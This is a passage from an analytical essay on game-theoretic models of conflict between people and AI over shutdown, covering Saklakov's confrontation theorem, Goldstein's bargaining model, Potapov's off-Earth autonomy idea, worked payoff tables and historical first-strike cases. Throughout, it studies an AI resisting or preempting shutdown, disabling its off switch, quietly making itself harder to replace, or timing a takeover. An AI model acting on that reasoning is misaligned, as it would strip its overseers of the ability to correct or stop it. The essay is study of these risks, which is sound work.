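Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or preemptively shutting it down, while the AI can cooperate or fight. The theorem assumes both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. If Δ is zero or more, there is no stable peace. If people trust an AI that loses nothing by fighting, it may turn on them, so they shut it down first. An AI that expects this has no reason to hold back. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Saklakov represents an aligned AI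 as one whose C is so large that it never fights.

The theorem is weaker than it looks, mainly because p depends on whether people trust the AI. If they do, they presumably stop shutting it down. Then p is zero, Δ is negative and the AI cooperates, which gives people no reason to preempt. Peace is therefore an equilibrium after all, even if Δ would be large at a one percent risk. The theorem holds only if people keep shutting the AI down at some steady rate even while they trust it. They might do so by accident, or because a better model has come out. Such a rate is plausible, since Salib and Goldstein note that software companies routinely replace old versions. But then the AI would be fighting to avoid retirement, and mutual suspicion would have little to do with it.

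Fear should also raise p. Saklakov concedes that Δ could rise if the AI expected an imminent attack, but holds it fixed. A fixed p leaves out both the calming effect of trust and the spiral in which suspicion makes shutdown more likely and the AI more dangerous.

The payoffs are another weak point, since Saklakov only describes them in words such as "high," "moderate" and "very low," which leaves the AI's critical risk undetermined. As an invented example, let γ be 0.99, r be 1 and C be 10, and let trust mean that people never shut the AI down. Cooperating with people who trust it is then worth 100 to the AI, and fighting them is worth 89. If people move to shut it down and it cooperates, it gets 0. If it resists with a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 99 − 10, or 9.8, and its critical risk is 11 / (11 + 9.8), about 53 percent. With a three-in-five chance, resisting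 is worth 49.4 and the critical risk drops to 18 percent.

The AI has more reason to strike first if it is good at resisting a shutdown in progress but helpless when it cooperates with one. If resisting would succeed less than about one time in ten, it is worse for the AI than accepting the shutdown, and fear gives the AI no reason to strike first. For peace to survive small differences of judgment in the example, people's critical risk would have to be above 47 percent in the first case and above 82 percent in the second. Saklakov describes the payoffs in words that are too vague to show whether it would be that high.

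The assumption that a takeover always succeeds also matters. If people would shut the AI down for good after a failed attempt, then at the one percent risk it would need about a 51 percent chance of success to justify trying, even if trying cost it nothing. Certain success also removes any reason to wait for better odds, so in Saklakov's model the AI should confront people immediately or never. Saklakov says in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI's chances improved or its costs fell over time. This happens when people's capacity to shut it down erodes.

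A smaller problem arises when Δ is exactly zero. An AI that people trust then gains nothing by switching to a fight, so peace is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, although a fragile one.

The hopeful half of the theorem requires people to know that Δ is negative, but Saklakov argues later in the paper that checking this may be impractical, since it means solving planning problems that become intractable for large systems. People who cannot check might shut down an AI that had no wish to fight. Saklakov accepts this and concludes that an AI's alignment has to be evident to people as well as real. This supports the claim about human haste without assuming that the AI is dangerous.

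Uncertainty is the starting point for other models in which both sides move. Saklakov draws on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a rational AI disables its off switch unless uncertainty or some other incentive gives it reason to allow a shutdown. Garber and colleagues later added private information to the game, so the AI may know things its overseers do not.

### Why the two sides might not make a deal

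Neither of the main models so far allows people and AI to negotiate. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, asks why they would fight if they could negotiate. He uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in the study of international relations. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that would leave both better off than fighting.

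Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side would win half the time, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any deal that gives both sides at least 0.4 is better than fighting. A deal can still fail if the sides disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep it.

Disagreement is dangerous when both sides are optimistic. If people think they would win 70 percent of the time, they will not accept less than 0.56 of the prize. If the AI thinks it would win 60 percent of the time, it will not accept less than 0.48. Together, these demands exceed the whole prize. Goldstein expects large disagreements because a score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict. There has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and the two sides might read the same evidence differently.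 Each side may also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows much about the AI's abilities.

Goldstein also expects some people to assume that AI will always be docile, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100 percent. In the example, people this confident could not reach a deal with an AI that put its own chance above 25 percent. But they would be in no hurry to use the off switch, since they would expect it to still work next year. This error makes conflict more likely, but it also reduces the pressure to act early that people are supposed to feel as their ability to shut down the AI erodes.

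The trust problem arises even if both sides know the odds of winning a war, because those odds can change. Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each prize, and the winner would take the rest. People would have a 90 percent chance of winning, so a war this year is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to them.

If the humans' chance of winning falls to 10 percent by next year, the AI will insist on at least 0.72 then, leaving them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them the whole of this year's prize, they would get at most 1.28 in total, so they do better to fight now. The AI could promise them more next year, but nothing could make it keep that promise once it was stronger. If their chance fell only to 70 percent, they could count on at least 0.56 next year, and a deal could give them 1.56 or more in total.

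This is the strongest formal argument so far that people would act in haste. They would only have to expect a much worse bargain later, even if they thought the AI would never attack. The size of the change matters a great deal, though. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon, who found that rational opponents may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. Goldstein worries that AI will bring sudden shifts, because new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow and because AI systems increasingly help to improve other AI systems. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or catch up.

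Goldstein adds that the rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. In the example, the AI would start a war it has a 90% chance of losing. That makes sense only if moving first improves its odds, but in the basic bargaining model the odds are the same whoever starts the war. The model therefore explains preventive war well, but it would need to include an advantage to moving first to explain a preemptive one.

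In the single-prize example, if whichever side attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each side, and no division of the prize can give both of them that much. If the first attacker would win only 60 percent of the time, each side would demand 0.48 and a deal would still be possible. A first-strike advantage can prevent a deal in the same way as overconfidence does, but because war is destructive, a deal can survive some of either.

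Shutdown is particularly hard to bargain over because, Goldstein argues, a deal about an off switch itself shifts power, and the side that gains power can then break the deal. Suppose the AI accepts a working off switch in return for a share of the company's computing power. Once the switch works, people can take the computing power back and the AI can do little about it. If people instead agree to remove the switch in return for good behavior, they risk the AI breaking its promise once they can no longer shut it down. Goldstein compares this to the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whichever side held the high ground would have had a decisive advantage later.

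Repairing a failing off switch shifts power in the same way. Fearon's result suggests that the two sides might agree more easily to a series of small changes, with the side that loses power compensated at each step, than to one large change. But Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in the related dispute over whether an AI may improve itself, because even limited permission would give it somewhat more power.

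The bargaining model assumes that both sides know they are in conflict, but people may not know whether their AI is misaligned. An AI that tried to open negotiations would reveal that it has goals its owner does not share, which on Salib and Goldstein's account is reason enough for the owner to replace it. A misaligned AI may therefore find it safer to say nothing, and its owner would then not know that there was anything to negotiate.

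Even if the two sides fight, they might both prefer to keep the fight small. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt in which a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that fights a total war against an opponent who holds back gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. The critical risk is exactly 50 percent, so with any extra advantage to escalating, small differences of judgment would be enough to make restraint break down.

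Human enemies have often held back by observing limits that both sides can recognize, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Schelling thought such limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein doubts that people and AI would have many such limits, since an AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. Shutdown raises the same difficulty, because the AI has no precedent for telling whether a company that suspends one copy of a model will stop there or is starting a complete shutdown. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question by assuming that every attack is total.

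### Leaving instead of fighting

In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy*, Alexey Potapov objects to Saklakov that an AI could move its industry off the planet. It would do so in stages, while cooperating with people on Earth. At first it would import precision parts and get only bulk materials locally. Later it would make more and more of what it needs. Potapov uses Mars as an example because it has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen as well as the elements found in ordinary rock. He thinks such a project might take several decades to a century.

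On this view, the terms that Saklakov holds constant would change as the project advances. The cost of confrontation, C, is high in the early years because a fight would cut the AI off from factories and parts that it cannot replace. The reward for normal operation, r, is also higher while the AI has access to them. The risk of shutdown, p, falls toward zero as the AI moves its machines out of people's reach. The most patient AI has the strongest reason to fight in Saklakov's model, but for Potapov patience can favor cooperation, because cooperation may be the faster and safer way to independence.

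The argument should hold for any route, not only space, by which an AI can reliably become less dependent on people without provoking them. It also corrects an omission in Saklakov's model, in which the AI can escape the risk of shutdown only by confronting people.

However, Potapov suggests adding a variable for the AI's dependence on Earth but gives no formal model, so the paper cannot show how long an AI would wait or how much risk of shutdown it would tolerate in the meantime. An AI that expected people to switch it off next week would have little reason to follow a plan that takes fifty years. Potapov also accepts that people may be unable to commit to cooperation if they become more afraid, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it will not seize a chance to take over. Once the AI is independent, how it treats people depends on its goals, so alignment is still needed.

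The more serious difficulty is people's incentive to strike first. The AI is reassured by the falling risk of shutdown, but that risk falls because people are losing the ability to shut it down. In Goldstein's terms, this is a very large shift in power, and people can see it coming. A slow shift might be easier to bargain over, but it also gives people many years in which to decide to stop the AI while they still can. Potapov replies that people have less reason to preempt if they expect the AI to cooperate early on. This answers the fear of an early attack, but not the worry about what the AI will do once nobody can shut it down.

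Potapov hopes that people would use the years when the AI still depends on them to improve their oversight, and would make its access to critical supplies conditional on staged constraints. If those constraints preserve people's ability to stop the AI, they also delay its independence, and the prospect of independence gave it a reason to cooperate.

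## A worked calculation of eroding shutdown capacity

None of the models of Salib, Goldstein and Saklakov combines a gradual loss of shutdown capacity with an advantage to moving first. The example in this section combines them, using invented payoffs because nobody knows what a shutdown or a takeover would be worth to either side. It can only show how the conditions for peace change as shutdown capacity declines.

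As before, V is the value of lasting peace, F of attacking first, W of both sides attacking, and S of suffering a surprise attack.

| Shutdown capacity | Side | V | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | People | 100 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Secure | AI | 60 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Threatened | People | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
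| Threatened | AI | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Nearly gone | People | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Nearly gone | AI | 60 | 58 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Only the differences between one side's own payoffs matter. Multiplying all of the AI's payoffs by ten would change nothing, so its payoff of 60 for peace does not mean that it values peace less than people do.

### From secure to nearly gone

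While shutdown capacity is secure, people can stop the AI even after it has attacked. A surprise attack therefore leaves them only 5 worse off than a fight that both sides start at once, and the AI gains so little by surprise that it would lose 40 by breaking the peace. Peace survives small differences of judgment if the product of the two sides' values of V − F exceeds the product of their values of W − S. Here the products are 1600 and 25, so peace would still hold even if the numbers were badly wrong.

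When the capacity is threatened, the off switch still works if people use it first, but an AI that moves first can disable it. Neither side would attack a peaceful opponent, since people would lose 40 and the AI would lose 10. But the products are now 400 for peace and 1200 for attack, so fear of being attacked is enough to break the peace, even though neither side values peace less than before.

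The AI would attack at a lower perceived risk than people would. If each side saw a one-in-three chance that the other would attack, people would still wait but the AI would strike first. The payoffs here are what each side believes them to be, so a mistaken belief has the same effect as a true one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about governments, which might become quicker to attack in a crisis even if their worries about a first strike were unjustified.

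Once the capacity is nearly gone, even a surprise shutdown mostly fails. It would leave the AI with 55, only 5 less than peace, and would leave people with 10. The products are 180 against 10, so fear again matters little. People's critical risk is high only because attacking would do them little good, so it is not a sign of safety. Peace now depends on the 2 points that the AI would lose by attacking. If its F rose from 58 to 65, perhaps because it no longer needed people to run its power stations, it would gain 5 by attacking a peaceful humanity. If people attacked, it would also do better to fight than to wait. It would therefore attack whatever it expected people to do, and reassuring it would not help.

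In this example, then, instability caused by fear peaks in the middle, and full erosion replaces it with plain vulnerability.

The change can be sudden even if the erosion is gradual. If the payoffs change linearly between stages, peace fails about three quarters of the way from secure to threatened and becomes possible again about halfway from threatened to nearly gone. Throughout that range, both sides would still prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, so checking only whether the AI would gain by attacking would not reveal that peace had failed.

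### When people expect a worse future

The human V of 100 assumes that peace will stay as good as it is. People who see their shutdown capacity shrinking may doubt this. If V drops to 80 in the threatened stage, their critical risk falls from 50 to 33 percent, and at 70 it is 20 percent. At 55 they get more from a shutdown (60) than from peace, so they have a preventive motive, meaning they are better off shutting the AI down even if they are certain that it will not attack.

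A drop to 55 can happen even if people don't think disaster is likely. If nearly all the value of peace lies in the future, they would assign 55 to a 55 percent chance of lasting peace and a 45 percent chance of losing everything once they can no longer stop the AI. The AI gets 30 by fighting an expected shutdown and nothing by waiting for it. The humans' motive to strike preventively therefore gives even an AI that wanted peace a motive to strike preemptively.

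People might still hold back if they doubted that they could act first. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, analyzed a nuclear version of this choice. In one case with equal forces, a side certain of striking first would do so, but a side with less than an 88 percent chance of striking first did better to stay out of the conflict. The same reasoning applies to people whose V is 55. If attempting a shutdown brings them 60 when it works and 0 when the AI notices the preparations and moves first, they need to be about 92 percent sure of acting first. This holds only if the AI would leave them alone if they made no attempt.

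### How far the middle peak depends on the numbers

The peak is partly built into the example, because the advantage of moving first is by far the largest at the threatened stage. If the payoffs moved in a straight line from their secure values to their nearly gone values, without passing through the threatened values, people would lose just as much control by the end, but fear would never lead either side to strike first. Halfway along, people's payoffs would be 100, 35, 27.5 and 22.5, and the AI's would be 60, 39, 33.5 and 30. The products would be 1365 against 17.5. On this path, the AI becomes harder to disarm by surprise as fast as people become easier to disarm, so neither side ever gains much from moving first.

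Kent and DeValk (1986) reached a similar conclusion about missile defense in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*. They found that the United States could move to a full defense against ballistic missiles without a period when either superpower had a great incentive to strike first. Such a transition was less likely if the defenses were themselves vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept deploying weapons that could destroy hardened targets but did not protect their own forces.

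Deriving the payoffs from the two sides' strength, instead of choosing each one by hand, gives a more general test. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, two sides fight over a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. A surprise attack raises the attacker's effective strength and lowers the defender's. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war reduces each side's payoff by 20, peace is worth 85 to each, and a surprise attack doubles the attacker's strength and halves the defender's.

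| Strength of the two sides | V − F, stronger side | V − F, weaker side | W − S, stronger side | W − S, weaker side | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 5 | 101 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 to 1 | 7 | 76 | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 to 1 | 16 | 38 | 33 | 22 | No |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 | No |

Peace fails only while neither side is more than about 2.7 times as strong as the other. An AI that starts out much weaker than people and ends up much stronger has to pass through this range. The calculation assumes the same advantage from moving first throughout, but that advantage matters most between near equals, because a surprise attack can then decide who wins.

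With these numbers, the peak in fear breaks the peace only if peace is worth between 80 and 90 to each side. Above 90, neither side attacks, even when they are equally strong. Below 80, an overwhelmingly strong side attacks even if it has no fear of being attacked, because it can take nearly the whole prize at a loss of 20. The peak in fear is therefore a fairly general result, as long as surprise is a real advantage, but war in the middle and peace at both ends is a special case.

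Baliga and Sjöström find a similar rise and fall through a different mechanism. In their model of disputed territory, a rising power becomes more willing to challenge the established power as it gains strength, and the established power becomes less willing to challenge it. If the two start out equally likely to make a challenge, the rising power's willingness grows by more than the established power's falls, so conflict becomes more likely. Once the rising power is strong enough, the established power mostly gives way and conflict becomes less likely again, though the established power still ends up worse off. This might describe people who grant an AI more and more autonomy because refusing would leave them even worse off, but it does not describe an AI that locks them out before they can concede anything.

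Canavan's calculations for unequal forces suggest the opposite. A nuclear power with about 5,000 weapons faces a weaker one whose arsenal grows from 300 weapons to a comparable size. Canavan gives each side a loss score for each outcome, counting both the damage it suffers and its failure to damage its opponent. The strong side loses 0.38 if it does nothing. If it strikes first, it loses about 0.1 while the opponent's arsenal is small, but about 0.5 once the two arsenals are comparable. The strong side is therefore most tempted to strike when the weak side has almost no weapons. The weak side, expecting an attack, would strike first if it could, although it would lose about 0.9 by doing so.

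The conflict with the middle peak comes from Canavan's assumption that the strong side wants to do damage for its own sake, which makes peace unattractive to it from the start. If its penalty for doing nothing were below 0.1, the incentive to strike first would disappear. Canavan thinks real countries probably want this less, since no such strikes have occurred, but adds that an opponent can only infer what they want. The equivalent in the three-stage example would be people who would rather be rid of a weak AI than live with it. The danger of a shutdown would then be greatest at the beginning, while people would still lose little by it, and fear would contribute little to that danger. The AI could have the same kind of preference in the last stage, as it does when its F rises to 65.

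Some erosion may also be safe. In the straight-line version of the example, peace held for most of the way from secure to threatened. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found something comparable when they asked how far a missile defense could weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. Nationwide defenses generally eroded stability, but some level of defense might stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country without eroding it. They thought the first phase of the planned American system would exceed that level. Nobody has estimated a safe level for AI, and the three-quarters figure applies only to the example.

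### An AI that expects people to hurry

The three stages treat an attack as a single event. Saklakov's formula in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* can show how the AI's incentive to confront people, Δ, changes with the risk of shutdown. Suppose again that the AI's discount factor is 0.99, its reward is 1 per step, and confronting people reduces its total reward by 50. Confrontation is then worth 49 to the AI, and Δ depends only on p, the chance of a shutdown at each step.

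| Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Value of cooperating | Δ if confrontation costs 50 and always succeeds | Chance of success needed if confrontation costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66.9 | −18 | 68% |
| 1% | 50.3 | −1 | 51% |
| 2% | 33.6 | +15 | 34% |

The chance of a shutdown at each step, p, is the chance that people try one multiplied by the chance that it works. Suppose they try at 2 percent of steps and half of the attempts work, so p is 1 percent. If the AI becomes harder to stop and only a quarter of attempts work, p falls to 0.5 percent and Δ falls from −1 to −18, which weakens the AI's incentive to strike first. But if the AI also expects frightened people to try at 8 percent of steps, p rises to 2 percent and Δ to +15, even though each attempt is only half as likely to work as before. The incentive to strike first grows when the expected rate of attempts rises by a larger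 factor than their chance of success falls. If people only doubled their attempts, the two effects would cancel out.

Whatever numbers are used, a higher p lowers the value of cooperating and leaves the value of a confrontation unchanged, so Δ rises. The sign of Δ, however, depends on the numbers chosen. At a cost of 50, it changes at a p of about 1.05 percent, and nobody could estimate a real AI's expectations that precisely.

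*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* points out that an AI has another option if it can lower the chance of a shutdown on its own. Suppose confrontation costs only 40 and p is 1 percent. Confronting people is then worth 59 and cooperating about 50, so the formula predicts a fight. If the AI could quietly halve p at no cost, for instance by making itself harder to replace, cooperating would be worth almost 67 and it would have no reason to fight. Such an AI would erode people's shutdown capacity to avoid a confrontation, but people might well think it was preparing for one.

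The calming effect of eroding shutdown capacity also depends on Saklakov's assumption that the AI gains only safety from defeating people. In the three-stage example, the AI's payoff for a surprise attack rises from 20 to 50 to 58 as people lose the ability to stop it. An AI that hardens itself against shutdown resembles a country that builds a missile shield, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel give a formula for how much the shield must reduce the harm from a surprise attack to help keep the peace.

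Suppose two otherwise equal sides each do 10 worse in the opening round if the other catches them by surprise than if both attack at once. One side acquires a shield that adds 1 to its payoff in every round of open fighting and takes 1 from anyone who attacks it by surprise. With a discount factor of 0.5, the shield helps peace if it adds more than 1.1 to its owner's payoff when the owner is attacked by surprise. With 0.9, it must add more than 9.9. With 0.99, the discount factor of the AI in the table above, it would have to add about 109, which is impossible because being surprised only costs the owner 10. So the claim that eroding shutdown capacity makes the AI less inclined to strike first holds for an AI that only fears shutdown. If the AI is patient and could also profit from winning, erosion may make it more inclined to strike.

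Uncertain success weakens the case for confrontation a great deal. Suppose confrontation carries no penalty of its own but works only half the time, and a failed attempt ends in permanent shutdown. At a p of 1 percent, trying is worth 49.5 and cooperating about 50.25, so Δ is about −0.75 instead of +48.75. At a p of 2 percent, the same gamble is worth about 16 more than cooperating. The last column of the table shows that the lowest chance of success the AI would accept falls from about two in three to one in three as it expects more human haste, as the claim about AI haste predicts.

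The result changes again if the AI's odds are improving. Suppose it would succeed 60 percent of the time now and 90 percent of the time in ten steps, again at no cost. Acting now is worth 59.4. Waiting ten steps and then acting is worth about 82 if p is 1 percent and about 75 if p is 2 percent, so the AI waits in both cases. It acts now only if p is above about 4.4 percent, at which point it sees more than a one-in-three chance of a shutdown during those ten steps. If its odds would improve only to 70 percent, it acts now when it sees a shutdown chance of about one in five.

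## Wars, nuclear crises and how far the comparison holds

States have started very few preemptive wars, which suggests that fear of being attacked first does not often drive them to war. Preventive wars, which states start because they expect to be worse off later, are more common.

### How often fear has started a war

The political scientist Dan Reiter counted the preemptive wars in his 1995 article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth." The article defines a war as preemptive if it breaks out mainly because the attacker expects to be attacked soon (quoted in Sudetic 2014, *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973*). The motive must be fear, not greed. Reiter found only three such wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 (reported in Betts 2003, *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*).

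All three cases are open to dispute. In 1914 the European powers' war plans relied on mobilizing and attacking quickly, so once one power mobilized, the others were afraid to wait. But RAND notes that German leaders also had a preventive motive. They expected Russia to become too strong to defeat and thought it better to fight now than in a few years, though they overestimated how fast Russia was growing. China feared that American forces would cross its border, but Betts is almost certain that they would not have. RAND calls 1967 arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war of the century, but Kurtulus (2007) doubts even that one in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*.

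*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) counts both kinds together and reaches a much higher figure. Its best estimate is that 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. Lindley counts a war if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. The databases do not record how close the threat was, so the figure does not separate states that feared an attack that week from states that feared one in ten years. RAND and Betts both think preventive wars are far more common than preemptive ones.

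Lindley also finds that the states that started these wars together had less than half the power of the states they attacked. States that attacked to change the status quo had at least twice the power of their victims. Lindley takes the difference as a sign of desperation. If that is right, the record supports the claim about human haste better than the claim about AI haste, because it contains many states that attacked from a worsening position and very few that attacked because the enemy was about to attack.

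Betts argues that preemption is rare because an opponent's preparations are hard to interpret. Troops moving toward a border may be about to attack, or their government may have sent them out of fear. *Preemptive War*, a lesson from the online course Game Theory 101, gives a simpler reason: the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the losses from the war. It adds that a smaller advantage still narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, so it can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons. Those wars would not appear in a count of preemptive wars.

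Scholars disagree about the size of the broader effect. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, considers the evidence mixed.

The count also leaves out how many crises there were in which both sides had exposed forces and expected an attack. Three wars in a century is a small number if there were hundreds of such crises, but an alarming one if there were only six.

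### Israel and Egypt in 1967

In mid-May 1967, Soviet intelligence told President Nasser of Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. Nasser asked the United Nations to remove its peacekeepers from the Sinai peninsula and moved at least 50,000 troops there within a week. Israel ordered a full mobilization on May 19, and on May 22 Nasser closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships.

Israel had reasons not to wait. The country was only 12 kilometers wide in places, and all but one of its air bases were within range of Arab artillery. To match the Arab armies it had to call up its reserves, and Betts notes that it could not keep so many people away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. Its aircraft were in less danger than Egypt's. Israel had begun building concrete shelters for its fighters because British and French planes had destroyed much of Egypt's air force on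 the ground in 1956. Kurtulus assumes the shelters were finished by 1967. Egypt had built none and had moved its planes forward to exposed airfields.

The fear of attack was greatest on May 26. That evening, Israeli intelligence saw signs that Egypt was about to bomb Israel's air bases and its nuclear reactor at Dimona, according to notes published with the declassified records by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Melman (2015), in *Declassified documents reveal Israel feared Egyptian attack on Dimona nuclear reactor*, confirms from army records that this was one of Israel's worst worries before the war. The government sent an urgent message to its foreign minister, Abba Eban, asking the United States to intervene with Cairo. According to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Ministerial Committee on Security Issues* (1967), ministers met to decide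 whether to attack but could not agree and postponed the decision.

By Kurtulus's account, the crisis then eased. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained their allies, Egypt stopped adding troops, and its best armored division took up defensive positions. But Israeli commanders were losing patience. In The Times of Israel's *A military and diplomatic noose is being cinched around us*, General Ariel Sharon tells ministers that their hesitation has made Arab states stop fearing Israel. Moshe Dayan, who became defense minister on June 1, argued that the longer Israel took to decide, the less it would gain from a war. The magazine New Politics concludes that Dayan was worried that Egypt would finish its fortifications, not that it would attack. On June 4 the head of military intelligence told the cabinet that he had Egyptian orders for an assault before the next day. New Politics doubts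 that he believed this, since he had wanted to strike on May 22, before anyone had suggested that Egypt would attack. By June 4, American opposition had also softened.

Israel attacked on June 5. Egypt lost 304 of its 419 warplanes, Jordan lost its whole air force, and Syria lost half of its own.

Kurtulus would call Israel's attack preemptive only if there was an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, the two sides were roughly equal in offensive strength, and both had offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy. The sides were roughly equal, but the crisis had eased and Israel's aircraft were well protected. Kurtulus therefore doubts that the war was preemptive, while admitting that important cabinet records were still secret. Sudetic replies that Israelis overestimated their own vulnerability, and that their beliefs matter more than the facts, which is correct when explaining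 their decision.

The order of events is a problem for both readings. Israeli ministers waited on the night when they had most reason to expect an attack. Israel struck ten days later, when an attack was probably less likely but the disadvantages of waiting had grown. Egypt's planes were parked in the open, but Egypt did not use them before Israel destroyed them. The historian Michael Oren writes that Soviet pressure stopped an Egyptian plan to attack in late May, but Kurtulus finds the criticism of this account convincing. The exposed planes seem to have contributed to the war mainly by giving Israel so much to gain from attacking, and much less by pushing Egypt to attack quickly.

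In 1973 Israel faced a similar choice and waited. In transcripts published by Ynetnews, the army chief says he can destroy the Syrian air force by noon and is "very tempted." Dayan replies that Israel cannot strike first this time, not even five minutes before the enemy does. According to Sudetic, Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed because the land captured in 1967 would let Israel absorb a first blow, and because she didn't want to lose American support. The theory predicts this restraint for a side that has less to lose from a surprise attack. But because American support was also at stake, we can't tell how much of the restraint came from the safer borders. Waiting also hurt Israel, since the Arab attack was very successful at first.

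### Cuba in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis had most of the conditions for a first-strike war. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The missiles stood above ground, and an air raid could have destroyed them. American missiles in Turkey had the same weakness and were the kind of weapon Ellsberg had warned about. RAND observes that the crisis does not fit neatly into the category of either preventive or preemptive attack. The threat was long-term, as in preventive wars, but the opportunity to remove it was about to close, which is more typical of preemption.

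President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready. On October 21 the general who would have commanded the raid told Kennedy that it would probably miss some missiles, even among those the Americans had already found. Kennedy announced a naval blockade the next day. American bombers went on what Betts calls hair-trigger alert. On October 27 a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the missile battery responsible, but he held off. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to take the American missiles out of Turkey.

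The Cuban missile crisis did not lead to war, despite vulnerable forces, a closing window for attack and a shooting. One reason was that any missile a raid missed could have destroyed an American city. Another was that Kennedy could order a blockade instead of attacking or doing nothing, which gave both governments another week to find a deal. The deal removed two sets of vulnerable missiles.

It is harder to say how close the two sides came to war, because the crisis could have ended peacefully whether the risk was one percent or thirty percent. American planners didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Betts lists the crisis among the cases that could have turned out like the First World War or worse.

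The years before and after the crisis are a better test of preventive motives. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and could see its advantage shrinking. In the early 1950s the secretary of the navy, a senator and an Air Force general were among those who called for a preventive war, and in the 1960s other officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities. None of these proposals was carried out. Stalin died within a few years of the first proposals, and by the early 1970s China was a tacit American ally. Betts believes these outcomes vindicate waiting. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

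The United States' decision not to bomb the Soviet Union is the closest historical parallel to people watching an AI become harder to stop, and it counts against the claim that they would act in haste. The parallel is weak on one point, because bombing the Soviet Union would have killed millions of people, and few people have a comparable moral objection to switching off a computer program.

### Why leaders would want near-certainty

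Weapons that are better at destroying nuclear forces might weaken this restraint. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that accurate missiles, and more recently better sensors, make nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy than they were in the Cold War. Their critics answer that the other side can hide, move or add weapons, and that a successful strike in a computer model may not persuade a president to order a real one.

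Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, applied the critics' case to AI in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. They accept that AI could help a country locate missile launchers and submarines, disable the networks that carry launch orders, and improve missile defenses. But they argue that a leader would have to be nearly certain of destroying the rival's entire nuclear force at once to benefit. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would make victory meaningless, and nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, or would order an attack even if he trusted it.

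Destroying every one of a country's submarines is difficult even when each attack is likely to succeed. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent for each submarine, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives.

The argument is convincing for a country that expects to stay at peace, but less so for one that believes an attack is imminent, since even a poor first strike may then look better than waiting. Winter-Levy also warns that AI could open "windows of vulnerability" if it improves faster than states can adapt. If the improvement is only in how a country analyzes data it already has, its rivals might not notice it, but they might still suspect it. A country that suspects its submarines are visible may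 shorten the time it takes to decide on a launch, even if its opponent has no intention of attacking. Better counterforce could therefore make war more likely even if a deliberate first strike never becomes attractive.

An AI that considered disabling human control would have the same difficulty being sure of success, since it couldn't rehearse the attempt in the real world, and failure might lead to its permanent shutdown. But this uncertainty would restrain the AI only if it could safely wait, and an AI that expects to be shut down may accept poor odds, as in the worked calculation.

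### What changes when the opponent is an AI

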